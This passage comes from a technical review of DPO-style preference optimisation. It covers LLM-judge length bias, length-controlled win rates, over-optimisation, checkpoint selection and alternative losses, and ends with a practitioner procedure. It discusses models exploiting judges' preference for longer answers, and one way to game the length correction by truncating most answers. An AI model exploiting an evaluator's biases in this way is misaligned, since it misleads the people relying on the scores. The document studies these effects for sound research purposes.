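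If this pattern holds for checkpoints from a training run, a judge's score could understate or overstate how much a model has got worse. A model might lose only a few points for making more factual errors, but many for giving the same content in fewer words.

Judges may also favour their own answers. When Dubois and colleagues used three models as judges, Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus gave it 28.2%. But all three judges ranked the five models tested in the same order, and Mistral Large ranked Claude 3 Opus above itself.

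### Correcting a win rate for length

AlpacaEval's designers originally left length uncontrolled because people in the data they had analysed favoured longer answers much as the judge did. This weakness became more serious once developers began competing for places on the leaderboard. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3% when it was asked to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when it was asked to be concise.

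Dubois and colleagues' correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both models had written answers of the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(judge prefers the model) = σ(model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term)

The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions. The coefficient φ measures how much length sways the judge in comparisons with this model. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from further length. The corrected win rate is the average prediction over all instructions with the length term set to zero.

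Suppose φ is 0.8 and a model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's but otherwise equally good. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, which gives a raw win rate of 65%, compared with 50% without that term.

After correcting for length, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed versions. The correction lowered the win rate of an open Mistral model tuned with DPO from 34.9% to 30.0%, and the model dropped eight places on the leaderboard. An ordinary GPT-4 model, whose answers were just over half as long, rose from 23.6% to 38.1%. Dubois and colleagues say this fits the hypothesis that open models had been exploiting the judge's preference for length.

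The correction can be exploited. If someone cuts most of a model's answers to a few characters and keeps only the best ones whole, the regression may attribute the losses to length and predict that the model would win with longer answers. When the researchers tried this on GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

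The correction also treats all extra length as a distortion. An answer that is longer because it covers a point the other one missed may lose some of the credit it deserves. The correction addresses only length, so a judge's preferences for tone and formatting remain.

### Answers that grow without winning more

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) link answer length directly to DPO training in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues and on Reddit summaries. The chosen responses are only about 5% longer than the rejected ones in the dialogues and 8% longer in the summaries. Yet the trained models' answers were, on average, about twice as long as the responses in the data, and a smaller β made them longer.

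The trained models' implicit rewards help explain this. Length had little or no correlation with the implicit reward on responses from the dataset, but it explained 30 to 46% of the reward's variance on answers the models wrote themselves. So the preference for length appeared mainly in text that no rater had compared, where the loss doesn't constrain the model directly.

Park and colleagues then added a length penalty to the objective from which DPO is derived. The loss on a pair with margin z becomes

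−log σ(z + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected))

With α = 0.01, a chosen response that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 1 to the expression inside σ, so the pair's gradient weight at the start of training is 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter response won.

On the dialogue data, ordinary DPO and the penalised version were each trained for two epochs at β = 0.1. Within the first 10% of an epoch, ordinary DPO's answers were almost twice as long as the fine-tuned model's, and its win rate had peaked. Length and KL divergence kept growing after that, but the win rate didn't improve. With the penalty, length barely changed at first and the win rate rose steadily. By the end, the penalised model had the higher win rate, with almost half the answer length and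 less than 40% of the KL divergence of ordinary DPO.

Park and colleagues attribute the early peak to DPO exploiting GPT-4's bias towards longer answers before it could learn subtler features of the data. If so, part of the early gain came from the judge's bias. The later plateau is harder to explain this way, because answers kept getting longer and the same bias should have raised their scores. Either their content was getting worse or the judge had stopped rewarding extra length.

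### Over-optimisation with a length penalty

Rafailov and colleagues tried the same penalty in their summarisation experiment, using Pythia 2.8B and a range of KL divergences. The penalty changed how win rate varied with KL divergence, but win rate still rose and then fell. They suggest the penalty may even have worsened over-optimisation. The penalised models won more often once length was taken into account, but at small divergences they did worse than ordinary DPO models.

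This result may be compatible with the steady improvement in the dialogue experiment, though the two seem to conflict. The penalised dialogue model moved away from the reference model much more slowly, so it may not have reached its peak win rate after two epochs. Plotting win rate against divergence, as Rafailov and colleagues did, would show a peak that could be absent from a plot against training time. The tasks also differ, since summaries have less room to get longer than chat answers do.

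In the same experiment, length explained more of the implicit reward in the 1B model than in the larger ones, and more in models that had stayed close to the reference. The effect of model size fits the idea that length drives over-optimisation, because the 1B model also over-optimised most. The effect of KL divergence is harder to reconcile with that idea, because judged quality fell when models moved far from the reference, where length explained a smaller share. But a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean a weaker effect. If the variance of the implicit reward grows from 1 to 4 while the share due to length falls from 40% to 20%, the variance due to length doubles, from 0.4 to 0.8. So these figures don't show how much length contributes at large divergences. The experiment with the penalty is better evidence, and it indicates that something besides length causes the decline.

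### When other tests disagree

A test with known answers doesn't depend on a judge's taste. Feuer and colleagues compared rankings of eight leading models on two collections of such tests, HELM and LiveBench, with their rankings on Arena-Hard and on Chatbot Arena, where people vote.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| HELM and LiveBench | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena and HELM | 0.68 |
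| Chatbot Arena and LiveBench | 0.65 |
| Arena-Hard and LiveBench | 0.51 |
| Arena-Hard and HELM | 0.40 |

The LLM judge agreed with the tests less than people's votes did, but the votes also differed from the tests. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from what people like in a chat answer, and would remain if human raters replaced the judge. These figures are rough because they come from only eight models, and with so few, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.9.

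Comparing models from different companies may not show what happens within one training run. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) followed four small models through five epochs of training at three values of β. They measured average accuracy on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, and length-controlled win rates against each fine-tuned starting model, averaged over two judges, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives their results for DPO.

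| Model | Best win rate | Accuracy at that checkpoint | Best accuracy | Win rate at that checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 16.3% | 32.8% | 33.1% | 6.2% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 71.8% | 35.0% | 36.6% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.5% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.5% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 64.0% |

The best checkpoint for chat was never the best for accuracy. For the 1B model, choosing by win rate instead of accuracy lowered accuracy by almost 4 points. For the 8B model, choosing by accuracy instead of win rate lowered the win rate by only half a point and raised accuracy by nearly 2 points. Picking the best of 15 checkpoints on two noisy measures would produce some gap by chance, so the smallest differences mean little. With Najafi and Fyshe's own method, MMPO, the best checkpoint for chat was also slightly less accurate than the best for accuracy at every model size.

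Their DPO runs also show large declines after the correction for length. At β = 0.01, the 360M model's win rate fell from 71.8% after one epoch to 53.2% after five, and the 1B model's fell from about 45% to 12%. A win rate of 50% would mean no change from the starting model. Najafi and Fyshe chose their settings by reward accuracy, which favoured β = 0.01 at every size. That may have disadvantaged DPO, and they were proposing a competing method, MMPO.

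Chat scores can fall while scores on other tests rise, as well as the reverse. In the Olmo 3 experiments, mathematics scores were still rising after chat scores had begun to drop.

### Objective mismatch

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call this kind of problem "objective mismatch". They borrow the term from research on agents that learn a model of their surroundings and use it to plan. The most accurate model isn't necessarily the one that helps the agent most with its task.

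RLHF can be divided into training the reward model, training the language model against it, and evaluating the result. Success at one stage may not carry over to the next, though developers tend to assume it does. A reward model usually agrees with no more than 60 to 75% of held-out human choices, a language model can exploit its errors, and the final tests may not reflect what users want.

DPO combines reward-model training and policy training, since the language model is also the reward model. As Lambert and Calandra point out, choosing the preference data and choosing the evaluation remain separate problems. The labels record what some raters preferred, the loss rewards wider margins between the preferred and rejected answers, and a judge with its own preferences scores the new answers.

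A mismatch between labels and evaluation is one possible reason the Reddit models declined and Zephyr didn't, since only Zephyr was judged by the same model that had ranked its training data. *The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper without experiments, so it can't show how much any one link contributes.

### Is the decline real?

Training can go wrong even when the labels and the scores come from the same source, which is some evidence against blaming a difference between the raters' taste and the judge's. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, quality rose and then fell even though the gold reward model's scores were correct by definition. About a quarter of Zhang and Ranganath's reinforcement learning settings also ended below the starting model. Neither result concerns an offline loss.

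The decline with offline losses has appeared with several GPT-4 models, Gemini, Claude Haiku and separate reward models as judges, so a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain it. The judges could still share a bias. Feuer and colleagues found that style ratings from all four judges they tested almost exactly tracked those judges' verdicts. Judges can also disagree badly about weak models, as they did about the 0.6B Qwen3 model, so results from the smallest models need more caution.

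Olmo 3's scores on logic puzzles fell along with its scores on AlpacaEval. Among tasks with checkable answers, this drop is the clearest evidence that the model really lost an ability, though the loss was not general, since its mathematics scores kept rising.

The judges' taste is also unlikely to explain a fall as large as 45% to 12% against the model's own starting point, after length control and with judges from two companies. A fall of a few points could come from a small change in tone or formatting, especially since judges penalised such changes heavily in Feuer and colleagues' experiment.

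Human evidence is limited. According to *RainbowPO*, AlpacaEval's designers validated it against 20,000 human annotations. Its length-controlled rankings correlate highly with Chatbot Arena's, but that correlation is across 38 models of very different quality. Telling a weak model from a strong one is much easier than ranking two checkpoints from the same run, so the correlation is little evidence that a judge can locate the peak. Chatbot Arena voters may also respond more to style than to accuracy, and Dubois and colleagues call the Arena only a "silver standard".

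Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* quotes the developers of an early Qwen model, who found that DPO improved their human preference evaluations but lowered benchmark scores. According to the same 2024 post, Starling Beta, a chat model tuned with reinforcement learning, rose ten places in Chatbot Arena even though its answers had become longer. People can therefore prefer a tuned model even when its other abilities decline, and they can accept longer answers. Neither case shows what happens after an LLM judge's score starts to fall.

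As of October 2026, no published study appears to have asked people to compare checkpoints from before and after the peak of an offline preference run. Such a study needn't be large. If people preferred the earlier checkpoint 55% of the time, about 800 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Matching the answers for length would help separate the effect of changed content from a reaction to longer text.

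## Ways to limit the damage and choose a checkpoint

Until someone runs such a study, developers have to choose checkpoints with the judges they have. They can also change the training so that answers get worse later or not at all. Many papers propose ways to do this and report beating DPO, but a method's inventors usually ran the tests themselves. DPO's results depend heavily on the learning rate and β, so a new method's lead of a few points may disappear against a well-tuned DPO run.

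### Choosing a checkpoint by its answers

The most direct remedy requires no change to training. A developer saves checkpoints throughout the run, tests each one on the same held-out prompts, and keeps the one with the highest win rate against a fixed competitor, regardless of validation loss.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a variant of this when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They used a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, to score each checkpoint's answers to about 470 held-out prompts, and kept the checkpoint with the highest length-adjusted score. They had removed any prompts that also appear in AlpacaEval 2, which they used for the final evaluation.

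With ten checkpoints, this takes 4,700 answers and as many scores, which is little work for a reward model but a lot for human raters. Noise is a bigger problem, because a win rate near one half from 470 comparisons has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. If all ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the highest of the ten win rates would be about 3.5 points too high on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts removes this bias.

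A developer may also choose the checkpoint that best exploits the judge. Lanchantin and colleagues used Athene-RM-8B both to rank the training pairs and to select checkpoints, so a model that had learnt the reward model's errors would also score well at selection. Answers grew longer during their chat runs with fresh samples, which they attribute to the reward model's bias towards length. They used two GPT-4 models as judges in the final evaluation, which gives some protection.

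Using a second judge can reverse the choice between two models. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* compares DPO with and without a length penalty on Anthropic's dialogues. The penalised version won slightly more often against the chosen responses when a reward model was the judge (83.9% to 81.8%), but far less often when GPT-4 was (58.0% to 71.1%).

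### Strengthening the constraint

Choosing checkpoints carefully can't help if the whole run was poor. Raising β is the simplest way to keep a model near the reference, but it also limits how much the model can improve. Mahadik and colleagues got their best average results with the smallest β they tried.

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation, and add a second penalty based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. Let ρ be a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log ρ over the trained model's responses, and the χ² divergence is the average of ρ − 1. For a response that has become 1,000 times more probable, log ρ is 6.9 but ρ − 1 is 999.

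Repeating the derivation of DPO with both penalties, and half weight on the χ² one, replaces log ρ in the loss with ρ + log ρ. The loss on a pair becomes

−log σ( β[ρ(chosen) + log ρ(chosen)] − β[ρ(rejected) + log ρ(rejected)] )

This method is called χPO. Suppose β = 0.1 and one response has a reward 1 higher than another whose probability hasn't changed. At DPO's optimum, the better response is exp(10), or about 22,000, times as probable as before. At χPO's optimum, it is only about 8.8 times as probable, because ρ + log ρ only has to rise from 1 to 11, where ρ is the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one.

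Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires the data to cover only the good model they compare the result with, whereas DPO's error bounds tend to require broader coverage. But the extra term has little effect on responses that lose probability, because ρ is then close to zero and log ρ dominates, so training can still lower the loss mainly by making rejected responses less probable.

The importance-sampling paper takes another approach, IS-DPO, which multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by a weight:

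w = [π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] × [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]

Statisticians use weights like this to estimate an average over one distribution from samples of another. If the reference model had generated the data and could generate anything the trained model does, the weighted loss would equal, on average, the loss on fresh samples from the trained model. Capping w stops a few pairs from dominating the loss but adds some bias.

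Every pair starts with a weight, w, of 1. In the earlier DPO example, the log-ratios had moved to +2 and −18, so w is exp(−16), or about one ten-millionth, and the pair has almost no effect on training. Small changes add up over long responses. If each token in two 200-token responses becomes 1% less likely, w falls to 0.018. Training therefore slows on its own as the stored responses lose probability, much as if the developer had stopped early.

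IS-DPO was tested by training Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries. At β = 0.01, its KL divergence from the reference model levelled off at about 30 and its win rate didn't fall. DPO over-optimised, as did versions of it with a length penalty or a likelihood term, but χPO did not. At β = 0.1, IS-DPO moved further from the reference model than the other methods and had a higher win rate, so it does more than tighten the KL constraint. The same "gold" reward model labelled the pairs and judged the summaries, so a mismatch between labels and judge can't explain DPO's decline here.

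In a chat test, all methods used β = 0.05 and one epoch of training. The first column gives win rates, judged by GPT-4, against the chosen responses in Anthropic's dialogues. The other two columns are for models trained on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Anthropic dialogues | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
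| IS-DPO | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

On the dialogues, IS-DPO beat DPO by about 3 points. The AlpacaEval differences are too small to rank the methods, since a win rate of 6% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 0.8 points. χPO did worse than DPO on the dialogues and on MT-Bench, despite its stability at β = 0.01. These χPO results come from work on a competing method, which may not have used the best settings for χPO.

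### Varying the constraint during training

DPO uses the same β for every pair and the same reference model throughout training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* introduces ε-DPO, which adjusts β separately for each pair. It estimates how far the chosen response would lead the rejected one in log-probability if the model had trained with a slightly smaller or larger β. To avoid training extra models, it mixes the scores that the two existing models give each token:

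- for the smaller value, β/(1 + ε), the scores are (1 + ε) × trained model − ε × reference model;
- for the larger value, β/(1 − ε), the scores are (1 − ε) × trained model + ε × reference model.

If the lead grows steadily as β falls, the pair gets the smaller value. If it grows steadily as β rises, the pair gets the larger one. Otherwise, the pair keeps the current β. The average over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step, so small changes can accumulate. With ε = 0.01, β would fall from 0.1 to 0.037 over 100 steps if every pair got the smaller value.

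The estimate assumes that the current model is already the best one for its β, which is least accurate early in training. Early checkpoints did tend to score lower when ε was larger.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference model instead. Their method, TR-DPO, has two versions. The hard update copies the trained model into the reference every τ steps. The soft update blends the two models' parameters at every step:

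new reference = α × trained model + (1 − α) × old reference

Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that DPO over-optimises because its loss flattens as margins grow, so that training can't easily reverse an early fall in the chosen responses' probability. A hard update restores the slope by resetting the reference to the current policy, which returns every margin to zero and every pair's gradient weight to 0.5.

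They tested this with 100 random seeds in the small artificial language that Rafailov and colleagues had used. DPO and IPO moved probability to sequences outside the data. The versions with an updated reference reduced the probability of those sequences and raised that of the chosen sequence. The large number of seeds makes this stronger evidence than the few runs in the original experiment.

The next table compares these methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with training pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts.

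| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 40.5% | 33.8% |
| TR-DPO, soft update | 43.5% | 46.8% | 34.7% |
| TR-DPO, hard update | 42.8% | 47.2% | 32.4% |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 44.9% | 36.7% |

The DPO and SimPO scores come from the SimPO paper, and each other method's scores come from its inventors. TR-DPO raised the raw win rate by about 9 points but the length-controlled one by only about 3, so longer answers probably account for much of its gain. ε-DPO led on two of the three measures here. On Mistral-7B-Instruct it also beat DPO, but its Arena-Hard score was 17.2%, below SimPO's 21.0%.

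TR-DPO helped more when training began from a base model with only brief fine-tuning. In that setting, TR-DPO with hard updates raised the length-controlled score from 18.2% to 27.7%, and the corresponding change to IPO, with soft updates, raised IPO's score from 14.4% to 29.5%. The IPO result is hard to explain by a flattening loss, because a squared loss doesn't flatten. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that similar dynamics may affect IPO. Another possible reason is that IPO with a fixed reference stops at a fixed margin, so updating the reference lets the model keep moving.

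The best settings also varied a lot between tasks. The soft updates in the Llama experiments used α = 0.8. With Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries, the same α lost to ordinary DPO in 75% of comparisons and won 19%, while α = 0.6 did slightly better than DPO. At α = 0.8 the reference model stays within a fraction of a step of the model being trained, so margins stay near zero and the loss stays near 0.693. The loss therefore can't be used to detect how far the model has moved from its starting point.

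Even at α = 0.6, TR-DPO lost more comparisons than it won with Pythia 6.9B on both dialogues and summaries.

The two papers disagree about how efficiently TR-DPO uses KL divergence. Gorbatovski and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from Pythia 2.8B to 150 provocative prompts. At high divergences, TR-DPO's answers scored better than DPO's at the same distance from the original model. The ε-DPO paper, which used Gemma-2-2B with PairRM as the judge, found that TR-DPO moved further from the reference than DPO and needed more divergence than ε-DPO for similar performance. The models, prompts and judges all differed, so neither result refutes the other.

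A third adaptive method makes it less clear why any of them work. *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from SimPO, which compares average log-probabilities per token and requires the chosen response to lead by a fixed target. AlphaDPO raises that target for pairs with a large DPO margin, which puts more weight on pairs that the model already separates well. ε-DPO tends to do the opposite, raising β, and so the size of the gradient, for pairs that the model separates poorly. Yet both methods beat DPO in their inventors' tests. AlphaDPO's reported length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 are up to 58.7%.

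### Protecting the chosen responses

Since chosen responses often lose probability during training, an obvious remedy is to add a term that rewards the model for keeping them likely:

loss = DPO loss − λ log π(chosen)

When a likelihood term is added to the DPO loss, its share of the total gradient on the chosen response's log-probability grows during training. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.05 at the start and 0.012 once the margin reaches 2. A likelihood term with λ = 0.01 contributes 0.01 throughout, so its share rises from a sixth to nearly half.

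DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* (2024), acts only when the chosen response has become less probable than it was under the reference model. With margin z, the loss on a pair is

−log σ( z − βλ × max(0, log[π_ref(chosen)/π(chosen)]) )

At β = 0.1, a model with log-ratios of +2 for the chosen response and −18 for the rejected one has a margin of 2. A model with log-ratios of −10 and −30 has the same margin, so DPO gives both the same loss. DPO-Positive with λ = 5 keeps the value inside σ at 2 for the first model but lowers it to −3 for the second, which raises the pair's gradient weight from 0.12 to 0.95. Training then concentrates on restoring the chosen response's probability.

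Keeping the probability of chosen responses high doesn't necessarily produce better answers, though. Shi, Land and colleagues found that the best chat models had mid-range log-probabilities, so a large λ could prevent useful changes. In the importance-sampling paper's experiments, DPO with a likelihood term over-optimised at β = 0.01 and did worse than plain DPO on the dialogues.

Lanchantin and colleagues also saw no benefit from adding a likelihood term to DPO on mathematics problems. They trained on fresh samples, and the chosen responses' probabilities had not fallen much, so the term had little to correct. Such terms make the most sense where shifting probability away from the chosen response does real harm, as when a model complies instead of refusing, or where developers mainly want short, accurate answers.

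### Refreshing the data

All the methods so far can work with a fixed set of responses. Alternatively, the model can write new responses during training, and a reward model or an automatic checker can rank them.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested how often the copy of the model that writes the responses needs to be refreshed by varying s, the number of training steps between refreshes. Offline training never refreshes the copy, fully online training refreshes it at every step, and semi-online training falls in between. They also ran GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that scores a group of answers to each prompt and favours those above the group's average.

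For mathematics, an automatic checker marked each answer, and each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer to the same problem. For chat, the reward model scored several answers to each of 1,000 real user prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a pair. GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval, whose scores are length-controlled, and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
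|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

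Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain on MATH-500 and a little under half on AlpacaEval. The starting model had written the offline responses itself, so unfamiliar data can't explain the gap. Refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing at every step in mathematics, but it made training unstable in chat, probably because 32 steps already covered all 1,000 prompts.

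That small set of prompts may exaggerate the chat result. Runs lasted up to 1,500 steps, or about 47 passes over the prompts. Online training used new answers on each pass, while offline training repeated the same pairs. A normal offline run uses tens of thousands of pairs for one to three epochs. The mathematics comparison is probably a better guide, since it drew on far more problems and scored answers by correctness instead of a judge's preference. These results are fairly independent, because the experiment compared established methods and wasn't designed to promote a new loss.

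Other abilities still need checking when a model trains on fresh data. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered the MATH-500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and maths prompts together raised it to 57.3% and gave slightly better chat scores than training on chat prompts alone.

Online training can also be unstable. When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model fixed during online mathematics training, answers sometimes became very short and performance dropped. The online mathematics runs beat offline DPO even though their entropy fell sharply, so the entropy warning sign that Shi, Land and colleagues proposed may be misleading for this kind of training. Generating answers took 8 GPUs on top of the 32 used for training. Generation can run in parallel with training if refreshes are less frequent.

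Developers can get some of the benefit by replacing only part of the data. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) started from UltraFeedback and an 8B fine-tuned model. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the answer a reward model scored highest became the new chosen response. The researchers then repeated the process with the model trained on the improved data.

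| Comparison | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One round of improved data against the original data | 52.7% |
| Two rounds against one | 52.1% |
| Two rounds against the original data | 58.6% |

Each round alone made little difference. If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, win rates of 52.7% and 52.1% would combine to about 54.8%, so the observed 58.6% suggests either noise or preferences that don't fit a single scale. The two-round model had also trained for longer, which may account for some of its lead.

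In a simplified mathematical model, Kim and colleagues found that picking the best of several samples speeds up learning most when the trained model is still far from its target. Close to the target, the loss has less curvature than with ordinary sampling, so the advantage is less clear.

### A procedure for practitioners

1. Set aside two groups of prompts before training, one for choosing a checkpoint and one for a final check. Add tests with known answers for any skill the model has to keep, since chat training cost Lanchantin and colleagues' model 12 points on MATH-500.
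2. Tune the learning rate and β together, using the actual data and model size, because Mahadik and colleagues found that good settings don't always carry over.
3. Save checkpoints from the first tenth of the run onwards, since win rates can peak that early, as they did in Park and colleagues' dialogue experiment.
4. Compare checkpoints by length-controlled win rate on at least several hundred prompts. If the leaders are within 2 or 3 points of each other, choose the one that does best on the tests with known answers.
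5. Test the chosen checkpoint on the second group of prompts with a different judge, and with people if possible. The length-penalty result, where GPT-4 and a reward model disagreed about which model was better, shows why one judge isn't enough.
6. If quality peaks early, have the current model write new responses and train on those before trying another loss. Lanchantin and colleagues got most of the benefit of online training from occasional refreshes.
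7. If new responses are too expensive, try IS-DPO or ε-DPO, but compare it with a DPO run that has had the same amount of tuning.
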